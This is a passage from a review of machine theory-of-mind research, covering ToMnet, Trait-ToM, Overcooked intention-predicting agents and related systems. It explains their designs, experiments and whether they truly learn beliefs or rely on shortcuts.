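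Agents can also learn to predict things other than destinations. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) criticises He and colleagues' design for relying on hand-made features and Raileanu's for needing a fixed list of goals. Its agent, MIX, has four encoders, which learn to predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, a future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. Another network learns how much weight to give each one.

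MIX generally matched or beat earlier methods in a simplified poker game, a chase, a foraging game and simulated football. The best mixture of encoders varied between games. In poker, where the opponent's card is hidden, the encoders for the opponent's observations and for future states became more important. Predicting what an opponent sees comes close to predicting what it believes, but an opponent's beliefs differ from what it sees when it has to rely on memory. For example, the woman outside the kitchen can't see the mug but still believes that it is in the cupboard.

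### Cooking with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together often develop habits, and then cooperate badly with a partner that has different ones. The usual remedy is to train one agent with many partners. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that this tends to produce a generalist that plays the same way with everyone. Their agent instead chooses among several specialist policies by predicting what its partner intends to do.

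They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a plate and serve. Training has three stages:

1. Ni and colleagues train ten pairs of cooks, with random extra rewards for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs develop different habits.
2. A program groups pairs that cooperate well when they swap partners. If two pairs each score 100 on their own and average 80 after a swap, their similarity is 0.8. A specialist policy then learns to work with each group.
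3. One network per group learns to predict its members' intentions, and a global network learns to do so for all the groups together.

An intention here is one of 44 labelled concepts, such as taking an onion from the pile or putting it in a particular pot. The label at each moment is the next thing the partner does with an object.

With a new partner, the agent starts with a random specialist. At every step, it compares each group network's predictions with the global network's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For example, if the global network gives a probability of 0.6 that the partner will fetch an onion, and two group networks give 0.7 and 0.2, the divergences are about 0.02 and 0.33, which favours the first group. The agent sums the divergences over all concepts and all steps so far, and uses the specialist for the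 group with the lowest total.

Ni and colleagues tested the agent with ten partners it had not trained with. It matched or beat the single generalist in six of seven kitchen layouts when both cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was limited. It also had the highest average score of the methods compared, except for an ideal agent that had trained with the partner it was tested with. In the hardest layout, Ni and colleagues varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75, and the agent improved more than the generalist did as the number grew.

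The new partners differed less from the original ten than a person would, because they were trained by the same method, with different random rewards. It is also unclear how much the concepts contribute, since versions with 11 or 6 broader concepts, or with just the six basic moves and button presses, did nearly as well as the one with 44. Most of the benefit may come from recognising a partner's style, as DRON did, rather than from knowing what the partner is about to do.

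None of the 44 concepts is a belief, even in kitchens where a cook can be wrong about what is in a pot, so the agent belongs with He's and Raileanu's. If a cook carries an onion to a pot that she thinks is empty, finds it full and leaves the onion on the counter, the label for the whole trip is "put the onion on the counter". Other researchers have trained agents to predict beliefs like hers directly.

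## ToMnet, a neural network trained to report other agents' beliefs

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict other agents' behaviour. In their last experiment, they added labels for what those agents believed.

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet no description of how actors see, plan or choose, and they wanted it to work on actors it had not encountered before. They treated this as *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. During training, the network is given a few episodes of an actor's behaviour, each a single attempt at a maze, and must predict what the same actor will do in a new maze. The actor keeps changing, so memorising particular actors helps little. The network does better if it learns to infer from a few episodes what sort of actor produced them.

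After training, the network's weights are fixed and hold what it has learned about actors in general. For each new actor, the network computes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents what it has inferred from that actor's behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the embedding to a posterior in Bayesian inference.

### Three networks trained as one

ToMnet has three parts:

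- The *character net* reads the actor's past episodes, one at a time, and adds up the results to form a character embedding.
- The *mental state net* reads what the actor has done so far in the current episode, together with the character embedding, and produces a mental state embedding.
- The *prediction net* takes both embeddings and the present state of the maze. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the actor will collect each object, and a map of the squares where the actor will probably spend its time.

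In outline,

*character = f(past episode 1) + f(past episode 2) + …*

*mental state = g(current episode so far, character)*

*predictions = h(present maze, character, mental state)*

where f, g and h are neural networks. Training adjusts all three at once to make the predictions more accurate. Nobody tells the network what a character or a mental state is, so the embeddings come to hold whatever helps it predict.

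Each maze is an 11-by-11 grid in which an actor can move in four directions or stay put. ToMnet receives the whole grid and every move as input, but not the actor's rewards, policy or field of view. Except in the simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million in total, the same number Jara-Ettinger gives when comparing ToMnet with infants.

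### Random actors and goal seekers

The first actors chose their moves at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five actions. In one population, nearly every actor strongly favoured a single action, while in another the actors chose more evenly among the five. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 actors from each population.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction here. If an actor has taken an action *n* times in *N* observations, the probability that it will do so again is

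*(n + α) ÷ (N + 5α)*

where α is small if actors in the population tend to have one favourite action. Suppose an observer has seen a new actor once, and it moved left. With α = 0.01, the probability of another move to the left is 1.01 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.96. With α = 3, it is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, hardly more than the 0.2 that the observer would have started with. ToMnet's predictions came close to these ideal values, although nobody had given it the formula. A network trained on one population did worse on actors from another, because it had learned the wrong expectations. When it trained on a mixture of two populations, it learned to expect both.

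The next actors had goals. Each maze contained four objects, and each actor strongly preferred one of them. Every step carried a small penalty, and collecting any object ended the episode. The actors could see everything and planned the best route. After watching a single episode, ToMnet could predict which object an actor would go for in a new maze. It also learned to predict the behavior of actors it had not observed before. If walls shut an actor in with only one object, for instance, ToMnet predicted that the actor would take that object, whatever its preference, because waiting would only add to the penalty.

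Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the actors a large penalty for each step. The penalty for two steps was about equal to the reward for their favourite object, so these actors usually took whatever was nearest. If ToMnet saw an actor make a long trip to the orange object, it predicted that the actor would go for orange from anywhere in the next maze. If the actor had taken a green object close by, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would again take something close. A short walk to the green object is weak evidence that an actor prefers green, and ToMnet had learned to treat it as such.

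### Blind actors, forgetful actors and actors with memory

In these first experiments no actor could be wrong about anything relevant. For the later ones, Rabinowitz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train neural networks as actors. Each actor earned a reward for reaching a star and another for then collecting its preferred object. There were three kinds:

- *Blind* actors sensed only their own last action and reward, though they could remember earlier ones.
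- *Memoryless* actors saw a window of 5 by 5 squares centred on themselves, and reacted only to what was in it.
- *Sighted actors with memory* had the same window and could also remember what they had seen.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these actors and tested it on another 120. The actors were less varied than one might expect from these numbers, because each set had only ten separately trained networks of each kind. The researchers made four versions of each network by swapping the inputs that represented different objects, so that a network that preferred the blue object would prefer the pink one instead.

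ToMnet saw four past episodes of each actor. It predicted that, from the same starting position, a blind actor would walk straight until it hit a wall, one without memory would take any object it came across, and one with memory would search the maze for the star. To find out which parts of the network mattered, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions without the character net, the mental state net or both. The table gives the prediction errors for the test actors (lower is better).

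| Version of the network | Next action | Objects collected | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With the character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With the mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

The error for actions is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the action the actor took. An error of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.33, and an error of 0.73 to about 0.48. Nearly all the improvement in predicting which object an actor would collect came from the character net, as expected if past episodes reveal an actor's preferences.

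ToMnet also revealed a difference that its designers had not noticed. When they restricted how much information the embeddings could carry, the memoryless actors fell into two groups. Some had learned to explore the maze clockwise, keeping the wall on their left, and others anticlockwise, keeping it on their right.

### Predicting what an actor will do after an unseen swap

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues changed the mazes so that reaching the star had a 0.1 probability of making the other four objects instantly swap places. An actor with a 5-by-5 window saw two squares in each direction, so it could react if its preferred object moved within that range. Otherwise, it continued as before until it came close enough to see the change.

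The experimenters trained ToMnet on 40 actors with sight and memory and tested it on 40 others. In a version of the Sally and Anne test, they made an actor walk past its target, a blue object, and on to the star. In some runs, the objects then swapped places. A swap made the actor much less likely to turn back if it could see where the blue object had been, but had no effect on its next move if it couldn't. ToMnet received a view of the whole maze, including every swap, and predicted the same pattern.

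A second test used ordinary mazes instead of a staged walk. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared what an actor would do after reaching the star, with and without a swap at that moment. ToMnet correctly predicted that nearby swaps would have a large effect and distant swaps a small one, but it overestimated the effect of distant swaps, and its predictions changed less sharply with distance than the actors' behavior did. It also predicted that an actor that missed a swap would correct its course later. When trained on actors with viewing windows from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, ToMnet adjusted its predictions to each actor's range of sight, which it had to infer from past episodes.

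In these experiments ToMnet handles false beliefs only *implicitly*. Its predictions fit a mistaken actor, but it does not output where the actor thinks the blue object is. Rabinowitz and colleagues modelled the tests on studies that measure where infants and apes look. An observer handles a false belief *explicitly* if it states the belief in a form that one can compare with a record of what the actor believed.

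### Training on the beliefs that actors report

The explicit version required a record of the actors' beliefs, so Rabinowitz and colleagues gave each actor an extra output that estimated, at every step, where the star and the four objects were. For each of these five items, the output assigned a probability to each of the 121 squares and to the item being absent. The researchers trained this output on the items' true positions, so an actor learned to make the best estimate it could from what it had seen. Its estimate became false when something changed out of its sight.

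ToMnet received a belief head with the same format and learned to reproduce these reports from the actors' visible behaviour. For each object, the training error is

*error = −Σ b(s) log b̂(s)*

where *b(s)* is the probability that the actor gives to square *s*, and *b̂(s)* is the probability that ToMnet thinks the actor gives to it. Suppose the blue object has moved unseen from square A to square B. The actor still gives A a probability of 0.9 and, for simplicity, gives B the other 0.1. If ToMnet outputs 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the error is about 0.36, close to the minimum of 0.33. If it follows the real state of the maze and outputs 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, the error is about 2.7. Training therefore penalises the network heavily for attributing its own knowledge to the actor.

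After training, ToMnet predicted that an actor's beliefs would change after a swap the actor could see and stay much the same after one it could not. It also learned that actors with small fields of view were more likely to have false beliefs. From past behaviour, it easily distinguished a blind actor from one with a 3 by 3 field of view, but it hardly distinguished 7 by 7 from 9 by 9, perhaps because those actors behave similarly.

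Bianco and colleagues are therefore right to tick explicit belief learning for ToMnet, but the tick depends on this last experiment. Without the belief head, ToMnet would belong with the systems that learn without explicit beliefs. Its designers chose the objects and squares that a belief could be about and supplied the labels. The network learned how sight and memory lead to beliefs, a relationship that Baker and colleagues had written into their model by hand.

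### What the labels measure and where they come from

The actors' reported beliefs don't cause their behaviour. An actor's memory feeds two separate outputs, one that chooses its action and one that reports where things are. Removing the second output from a trained actor wouldn't change how it walks through the maze. An actor could in principle report that the blue object was in the north and walk south to get it. In practice, reports and actions largely agreed, since actors that could see less reported more false beliefs and acted accordingly. Still, the labels show what an actor would report, and treating those reports as the beliefs that guide its actions is an assumption.

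ToMnet also predicts beliefs and actions separately. Its belief head and action head share most of the prediction net, but the predicted action doesn't depend on the predicted belief. The network could predict that an actor expects to find the blue object at A and still predict that the actor will walk to B.

Getting the labels is a more serious problem outside a simulation. At each step, an actor supplies 5 × 122 = 610 probabilities. Nobody could question the woman in the kitchen every second about everything in the room, and she would probably name a place rather than give a set of probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a "rich communication channel" to the actor's beliefs and probably won't scale as it stands. They leave open whether the sparser information people give each other would be enough. They also suggest that an observer could learn from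 its own mental states, to which it has better access, and Bianco and colleagues later put this idea into practice. Even with plenty of labels, a network couldn't have an output for every fact that somebody might have a belief about.

ToMnet's task is also easier because its input always shows the whole grid, including where the objects are, whether they have moved and what lay within the actor's reach. A robot that had been in the hall when the flatmate moved the mug would have to work out what the woman had seen from an incomplete record of the room. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

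### Whether ToMnet found a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a simple rule that earns a high score on a task without the ability the task is supposed to require. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass behind them. Aru, Labash and colleagues argue in *Mind the gap* (2022) that researchers should expect shortcuts from networks trained on theory-of-mind tasks too, because training rewards correct answers however the network arrives at them. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment by Labash, Aru and others, in which a weaker agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent wasn't looking at it. The weaker agent might have taken the dominant agent's perspective, but it could also have combined that agent's position and orientation with the position of the food.

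Aru and colleagues suggest that ToMnet might likewise have used positions and distances in its false-belief tests, though they did not examine the network. The objection is plausible because an actor with a 5 by 5 window sees whatever is within two squares and nothing beyond. A network that learned that changes more than two squares away don't affect the next move would pass the first false-belief tests without any record of what the actor had seen.

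Rabinowitz and colleagues scored the swap tests by how much a swap changed the predicted behaviour. A network that ignored distant objects altogether would correctly predict no change after a distant swap, even if it did not represent where the actor believed its favourite object was. Such a network would make errors elsewhere in training, though, because actors with memory go back for objects they have seen.

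Other results make a crude shortcut less likely. ToMnet showed the same overall pattern when it was trained only in mazes without swaps, so it can't simply have memorised how actors respond to swaps. Actors in those mazes still had to search for objects they hadn't found yet, so the network may have extended what it learned from ignorant actors to mistaken ones. Ignoring objects beyond one fixed distance wouldn't have been enough for the mixed population, where the network had to estimate each actor's range of sight. A shortcut explains the belief head's output even less well, because the belief head has to identify the square where the actor last saw the object, and ignoring distant objects isn't enough to do that.

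One could still describe all this as a rule about distances, with a different limit for each actor and a memory for old positions, and that rule accurately describes how these actors form beliefs. It would give wrong answers only in a maze where distance didn't determine what an actor could see, for instance if a wall blocked its view of the next square. ToMnet would probably fail there without more training, as Zeng's robots would if a blindfold turned out to be transparent.

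Aru and colleagues recommend examining the network's internal activity. A researcher could train a simple classifier to read an actor's belief from it, then remove the units that carry this information and check whether the predictions get worse. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a similar but coarser test on the actors from before the swap experiments. When they gave the prediction net a different actor's mental state embedding, the error for the next action rose from 0.73 to 1.20. With another actor's character embedding it rose to 1.69, which is worse than guessing evenly among the five actions. The network clearly used both embeddings, but the test can't show whether the mental state embedding contained anything like a belief.

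More direct evidence of shortcuts comes from ToMnet-G, an extended version of ToMnet. In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) built a test from 3D animations based on studies of infants. An observer watches an actor in one or more videos, then rates how surprising the actor's behaviour is in a new one. The new videos come in pairs, and in one of each pair the actor behaves out of character, wastes effort or breaks the laws of physics. The observer is correct if it rates that video as more surprising, so guessing gives 50%. Shu and colleagues compared ToMnet-G with a Bayesian program that had planning and physics built in.

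| What the test contained | ToMnet-G | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|
| Types of trial seen in training | 90% | 96% |
| A type of trial left out of training | 65% | 94% |
| A whole scenario left out of training | 71% | 94% |

Individual human observers scored 91%. ToMnet-G did nearly as well on familiar trials, but Shu and colleagues found that part of its success came from a cue. In some types of trial, the actor always moved away from an object behind a difficult obstacle, and the network used this pattern instead of inferring the actor's preferences and how much effort it would make. When the researchers excluded trials in which an actor passed through a wall from the training data, ToMnet-G rated the impossible path as the less surprising one in 95% of pairs. Much of the Bayesian program's lead comes from knowledge its designers supplied, and the test contains no false beliefs. The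 results still show that a network of this family can score nearly as well as a person on familiar trials without a usable model of what actors want or can do.

Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin reached a harsher conclusion in a short paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt the network as ToMnet-N, which predicts an actor's path one step at a time. It passed their version of the Sally and Anne test, but they attribute its success mostly to pattern recognition, helped by training data in which about a tenth of the examples involved false beliefs. The original ToMnet's results without swaps don't fit that explanation well. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin also removed the mental state net to discourage shortcuts, so ToMnet-N's behaviour may not show how a network that has one would behave.

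### Later networks on the same plan

Other researchers have reused ToMnet's design more often than its belief labels. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using one model to make predictions about several kinds of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers. Ni and colleagues also used the design for the networks in their cooking agent that predict intentions.

*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) changed how the network uses an actor's character. In ToMnet, the character embedding is an additional input to a prediction net whose weights are the same for every actor. In Trait-ToM, another network turns the embedding into the weights of two of the prediction net's layers, and these weights change whenever the observer sees more of the actor's history. For example, the prediction net could give a large weight to the place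 where an actor last saw a door if that actor goes back to check, and almost no weight if it searches at random.

Their actors had to fetch a key and take it to a door of their favourite colour. There were 32 types of actor, which differed in colour, range of sight and whether they searched at random or tested guesses about where things were. At each step an actor reported its intention to find, go to or pick up something, and these reports served as training labels. When all types were mixed in training, Trait-ToM predicted the intentions of the guess-testing actors with 82% accuracy and ToMnet with 76%. Nguyen and colleagues also trained the observers on one type at a time, without returning to earlier types, as might happen to a robot that changes workplaces. Both did much worse, but Trait-ToM was still more accurate. With the types in the harder of the two orders, it scored 55% on the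 guess-testing actors and ToMnet scored 47%.

In the false-belief test, two doors swapped places while the actor was away. Both networks predicted fairly accurately how much this would change the actor's later path. For actors with the smallest window, the correlation between the predicted and true change was 0.936 for Trait-ToM and 0.929 for ToMnet, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

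Nguyen and colleagues then used the predictions to guide an assistant that could direct the actor's moves but was penalised for doing so. The assistant that learned when to step in had more success with Trait-ToM's predictions than with ToMnet's, and it intervened less often. They regard this as an indirect test of false-belief understanding, modelled on studies in which infants help a mistaken adult. But the assistant could see the whole maze, so once it had identified the actor's favourite colour, it could steer the actor to the right door without representing where the actor thought the door was.

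Trait-ToM has no belief head and belongs with the systems that learn without beliefs. Its actors would have been well suited to training one, because their program stored where they believed each object to be and used this to decide where to go. Labels taken from that program would have recorded beliefs that caused behaviour, unlike ToMnet's labels.

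## Two observers that predict mistaken behaviour

An observer can predict what a mistaken actor will do without outputting what the actor believes, as ToMnet did before its designers added an output for beliefs. Two later systems also learn to make such predictions. One draws a robot's future path on a camera image, and the other stores the behaviour it observes in a model of human memory. Bianco and colleagues mark only the second as learning beliefs explicitly, but neither system outputs a belief.

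### A path drawn on a camera image

ToMnet received a description of each maze with the walls, objects and actor already marked. *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind* (Chen, Vondrick and Lipson, 2021) tested whether an observer could work from raw images instead. A camera looked down on a small arena containing a robot, one or two green circles that stood for food, and sometimes a red box. The observer, a neural network, received one image of 64 by 64 pixels and had to produce a second image showing how the episode would end. In this second image, the robot's path appeared as a dark smear and the circle it had "eaten" was gone. No labels identified the green circles as food or marked which pixels were the robot. Training only reduced the squared difference between the pixels of the network's image and those of the real final image.

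Chen and colleagues programmed the robot with four behaviours:

- It goes straight to the green circle.
- It makes one turn on the way.
- It zigzags there through two turning points.
- It goes straight to the circle if the box doesn't block its view, and otherwise stays where it is.

For the first three behaviours, the input image included the first half of the robot's path. For the fourth, it showed only the starting position. A prediction counted as a success if the drawn path came within one robot's diameter of the target. The network succeeded in 98.5% of test cases on average, not counting the 6.65% that the scoring software couldn't measure. Chen and colleagues also gave the network only the starting position for all four behaviours. That image didn't show which path the robot would take, and the network drew either one of the possible paths or a blur.

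Another experiment tested whether the observer took the robot's view into account. The arena now had two circles, and the robot always went to the nearest one it could see. A circle counted as visible if no obstacle crossed the straight line between it and the robot, so the robot didn't need a camera. Chen and colleagues trained the observer either only on cases where the nearest circle was visible or on an even mix of visible and hidden cases.

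| Training examples | Success when the nearest circle was visible | Success when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cases only | 97.3% | 56.8% |
| Half visible, half hidden | 98.2% | 100% |

When the experimenters moved the box so that it hid the farther circle instead of the nearer one, the observer changed its prediction to match. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network had to encounter hidden cases in training before it could learn to take the robot's perspective. The 56.8% is puzzling, because a network that had learned "the robot goes to the nearest circle" should have failed on nearly all the hidden cases. Perhaps the network drew blurred paths that reached both circles, and the scoring software counted these as successes.

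This is a test of ignorance, though Chen and colleagues call it a false-belief test. The robot has never seen the hidden circle, so it is like the guest who doesn't know where the mug is, not the woman who is sure it is in the cupboard. An observer that receives a single picture could not infer her belief, because a picture of the kitchen after the move doesn't show where the mug used to be.

A network could also predict the robot's behaviour without representing its beliefs. The robot always goes to the nearest green circle with no red in between, so a network that had learned this rule about colours and lines would pass every trial.

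### A memory of what actors did

Thuy Ngoc Nguyen and Cleotilde Gonzalez wanted an observer that predicts as people do, including their mistakes. They describe it in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans* (2021), which the table dates to 2022. They used instance-based learning, a theory of how people make decisions from experience. In this theory, a person stores each experience as an *instance*, which consists of a situation, an action and its outcome. To judge an action, the person combines the outcomes that come to mind. The formulas for memory come from ACT-R, the family of cognitive models that Hiatt and Trafton used for their robots.

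Each instance *i* has an activation, which measures how easily it comes to mind:

*Aᵢ = ln Σ (t − t′)⁻ᵈ + σ ln[(1 − γ) ÷ γ]*

Here t is the present time, and the sum runs over the earlier times t′ at which the model observed this outcome. The number d sets how fast memories fade. The last term adds noise, with γ drawn at random between 0 and 1 and σ setting the size of the noise. Activation then determines the probability that the model retrieves the instance:

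*pᵢ = exp(Aᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(Aⱼ ÷ τ)*, with *τ = σ√2*

The *blended value* of action a in situation s is the average of the stored outcomes xᵢ, weighted by these probabilities:

*V(s, a) = Σ pᵢ xᵢ*

Nguyen and Gonzalez used the customary values d = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, which make τ about 0.35, and did not tune them.

Suppose that moving left from a certain square led to a reward of 1 in the previous time step, and to nothing 4 and 16 steps ago. Without the noise, the activation of the rewarded instance is ln 1 = 0, and that of the unrewarded one is ln(0.5 + 0.25), or about −0.29. The retrieval probabilities are then about 0.69 and 0.31. The blended value is therefore 0.69, so the one recent success outweighs the two older failures. A plain average of the three outcomes would be 0.33.

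An agent that acts on this model chooses the action with the highest blended value. The observer is the same model, but Nguyen and Gonzalez fill its memory with the paths of the actor it has watched. It infers from these paths which object the actor prefers, and uses that preference to predict what the actor will do elsewhere.

In the first experiment, the actors were reinforcement learning agents that each had a favourite among four coloured objects, and they moved in gridworlds like ToMnet's. After watching 500 episodes, the observer had to predict an actor's first move in a new gridworld and the object it would take. In the "simple" worlds, the favourite object was at most one step farther away than the nearest of the others. In the "complex" worlds, it was at least four steps farther away, so the actor had a reason to settle for a closer object.

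| Type of gridworld | First move predicted correctly | Object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55% | 60% |
| Random | 45% | 53% |
| Complex | 34% | 35% |

Guessing would give 25%. The actors themselves often took the wrong object in complex worlds, which made them harder to predict.

Nguyen and Gonzalez then gave the task to 198 people, who watched 20 episodes and made predictions in six new gridworlds. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the observer's at any level of difficulty. This is some support for the model, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that people and the observer were equally accurate, and each person faced only two worlds at each level. People also needed far fewer episodes than the observer.

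The participants also answered questions about false beliefs, about what one person thinks another thinks, and about how a scene looks from another position. Their scores on these questions did not correlate significantly with their accuracy in the gridworlds, so predicting these actors may require little of the ability the questions measure.

### Actors that miss a swap

The second experiment adapts ToMnet's swap test. The blue object is the actor's favourite. If it is within two squares when the swap happens, the actor changes its plan. Otherwise, the actor goes back to where the object was.

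Nguyen and Gonzalez had 100 actors move at random, 100 use reinforcement learning, and 100 use the instance-based model. They measured how much a swap changed where the actor ended up, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different places). For both kinds of learning actor, the score was close to 0 when the swap was out of sight, and the observer predicted this.

In an earlier version of the work, Nguyen and Gonzalez's *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind* (2020), the typical prediction error was 0.048 for instance-based actors, 0.071 for reinforcement learning actors and 0.242 for random ones. Nguyen and Gonzalez had expected the observer to predict actors built like itself most accurately. But the instance-based actors were also better at responding to swaps they could see, which by itself made them easier to predict.

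The observer's training makes its success less impressive. Nguyen and Gonzalez gave it the distance of each swap, whereas ToMnet had to learn that distance mattered. Their observer then learned how often an actor went back to the old location after swaps at each distance. Suppose an actor went back in 90 of 100 episodes when the swap was four squares away, but in only 10 of 100 when it was one square away. The observer could pass the test by repeating this pattern, without any notion of what the actor saw or believed.

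The random actors rarely went back to the old location, even after a swap they couldn't see, because they were wandering. The observer treated them as if they had noticed the swap, which shows that it was relying on their behaviour. If it had used distance to work out what an actor could see, it would have needed another explanation for the wandering.

### Where the two observers belong

Nguyen and Gonzalez have their observer predict the actor's next move, the object it will take, and whether it will go back to the old location. They never ask where the actor thinks the blue object is, and training provides no belief labels. Their wording may have contributed to the tick in the table. In the experiment with people, they call a participant's correct guesses about objects "correct predicted beliefs (agent's consumed goal)", although the object an actor takes is evidence of what it wants rather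 than a statement of what it believes.

The tick also fits poorly with Bianco and colleagues' own text. In their conclusion, they group this observer with Chen's network and ToMnet as models that "focus on predicting beliefs-driven actions". Elsewhere they say that Nguyen and Gonzalez assumed a setting similar to that of Rabinowitz and colleagues. The gridworlds and the swap test are similar, but Nguyen and Gonzalez did not repeat the experiment with reported beliefs for which ToMnet received its tick.

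Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer belongs with the systems that learn without beliefs. One could defend the tick because the observer answers much the same question as "Where will Sally look?", which psychologists use to test whether a child understands false beliefs. But the child hasn't first watched Sally come back to the basket hundreds of times. ToMnet is therefore the only one of the 17 systems that explicitly learns beliefs.

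Chen's network belongs in the same class. The cross for beliefs is correct, but the tick for other mental states is generous, because Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided asking whether the observer could identify the robot's goal, and it learned only to produce a picture of the robot's behaviour.

### Food that a rival can't see

An agent can also learn to act on what another agent sees without predicting anything about that agent. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020; preprint 2019), Labash, Aru and colleagues ran the experiment that Aru and colleagues later used to illustrate shortcuts. They based it on an experiment with chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee usually loses food to a dominant one, but it got more when the dominant animal couldn't see one of the pieces.

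In the simulated version, the subordinate agent gains 1,000 points if it eats food outside the dominant agent's field of view, loses 1,000 if it eats food inside it, and loses 0.1 for each step. After 20 million steps of training, the best version of the agent took the food in 93.4% of the cases where this was safe and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where it wasn't.

Labash and colleagues also varied how the agent perceived its surroundings and moved. The best version perceived everything relative to its own body and moved forward, backward, left or right. A version that used a fixed map and moved by compass directions took the safe food in only 78.5% of cases. But the map was the better input when they trained the network only to state whether the dominant agent could see the food. The network was then more than 90% correct after four passes through the training data, compared with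 about 83% after twenty passes with the body-centred view. An agent may therefore act badly even when its input makes it easy to work out what the other sees.

Labash and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect from the agents' internal activity whether the dominant agent could see the food. It worked for three of the four combinations of input and movement. This shows that the activity contained the information, but not that the agents used it.

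They accept that the lack of obstacles let the agents use simpler cues, and that the agents probably did so instead of reconstructing the other's view. They call this "level 0" perspective taking, meaning passing a test after extensive training on it, whereas the chimpanzees had no such training.

The agent also responds only to what the dominant agent sees now. If the dominant agent had looked at the food and then turned away, it would still know the food was there, but the rules would reward the subordinate for taking it. To track beliefs, an agent would need to include what the other agent saw earlier, which Labash and colleagues leave to future work. Their agent doesn't output beliefs and isn't trained on belief labels, so it too learns without beliefs.

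### How to tell a learned response from reasoning about beliefs

Someone who opens a door for a colleague may have thought about what she wants or may be acting out of habit, and she can't tell which. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) use this example in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* to separate behaviour from the mechanism behind it. They also mention Maia, a chess program that learned from human games. In positions with several sensible options, Maia correctly predicts a human player's next move about half the time, without representing what the player is thinking.

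Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give a more extreme example. In the mirror test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks in a mirror and touches its own forehead instead of the reflection. An engineer could make a robot pass by programming it to raise an arm to its forehead whenever its camera picks up a red dot. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a system gives the same answers as people from whether it computes them the same way.

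Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can prove that an observer fully models the actor. But an experiment can rule out a particular shortcut by testing a case where it gives the wrong answer. For Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer, such a case could use the wall that would probably mislead ToMnet, placed between the actor and a blue object one square away. An observer relying on a record of distances and returns would predict that the actor notices the swap, while one that tracked what the actor can see would predict that it doesn't.

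Chen and colleagues tested their network on unfamiliar scenes. It still worked when they changed the sizes of the robot, box and circles. When they gradually blended the colours of the box and circles into each other, it performed worse at 40% of the way and failed at 60%. That failure reveals little, because past the halfway point a box looks more like food than like an obstacle. A blue box would be a better test, but the network would have no way to determine whether the box blocks the view or is made of coloured glass.

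The experimenters could solve this by showing the observer a few episodes in which a robot ignores food behind a blue screen, then asking for a different kind of prediction, such as where a robot with a memory will search if someone moves the food while the screen is in the way. If the observer keeps one record of what the robot has seen and uses it for all its predictions, what it learned about the screen should carry over to the new prediction. If it has learned a separate response for each situation, it will need new examples.

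Some researchers already test observers beyond their training. In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) built a set of tasks from the same kind of feeding competition that Labash and colleagues used. A small network without a special mechanism for theory of mind was highly accurate when its training covered the full variety of tasks, but had trouble generalising. In *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda replaced the parts of a rule-based player with neural networks, one after another, to find which abilities a network can learn from narrow experience.

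Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend testing systems in real social situations and making sure that these are unexpected. Whether a situation is unexpected depends on the system's training data. If designers added walls to the training of Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer, it could learn how often actors return when there is a wall, and passing the wall test would no longer prove much. Researchers would then have to examine the system's internal activity, as Aru and colleagues advise.

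## Learning about others' beliefs from one's own

ToMnet learned to report beliefs because its actors supplied labels for their beliefs at every step, which people can't do. A robot can supply such labels for its own beliefs. While it searches a kitchen for a mug, its program can record the probability it assigns to each place the mug might be, along with the robot's position and movements. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, Bianco and Ognibene (2022) proposed training a model of other agents on such records, which they call self-observation. Bianco and colleagues developed the idea in the 2024 paper that contains the table of 17 systems.

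### The planner that supplies the labels

The agent has two parts. A planner does the searching, and a neural network learns to predict what searchers will do.

The planner searches for a target in 11-by-11 gridworlds with varying walls. It knows the walls and its own position, but it sees the target only within a 5-by-5 window. Its belief assigns each square a probability of containing the target, and a Bayesian filter updates these probabilities after every step.

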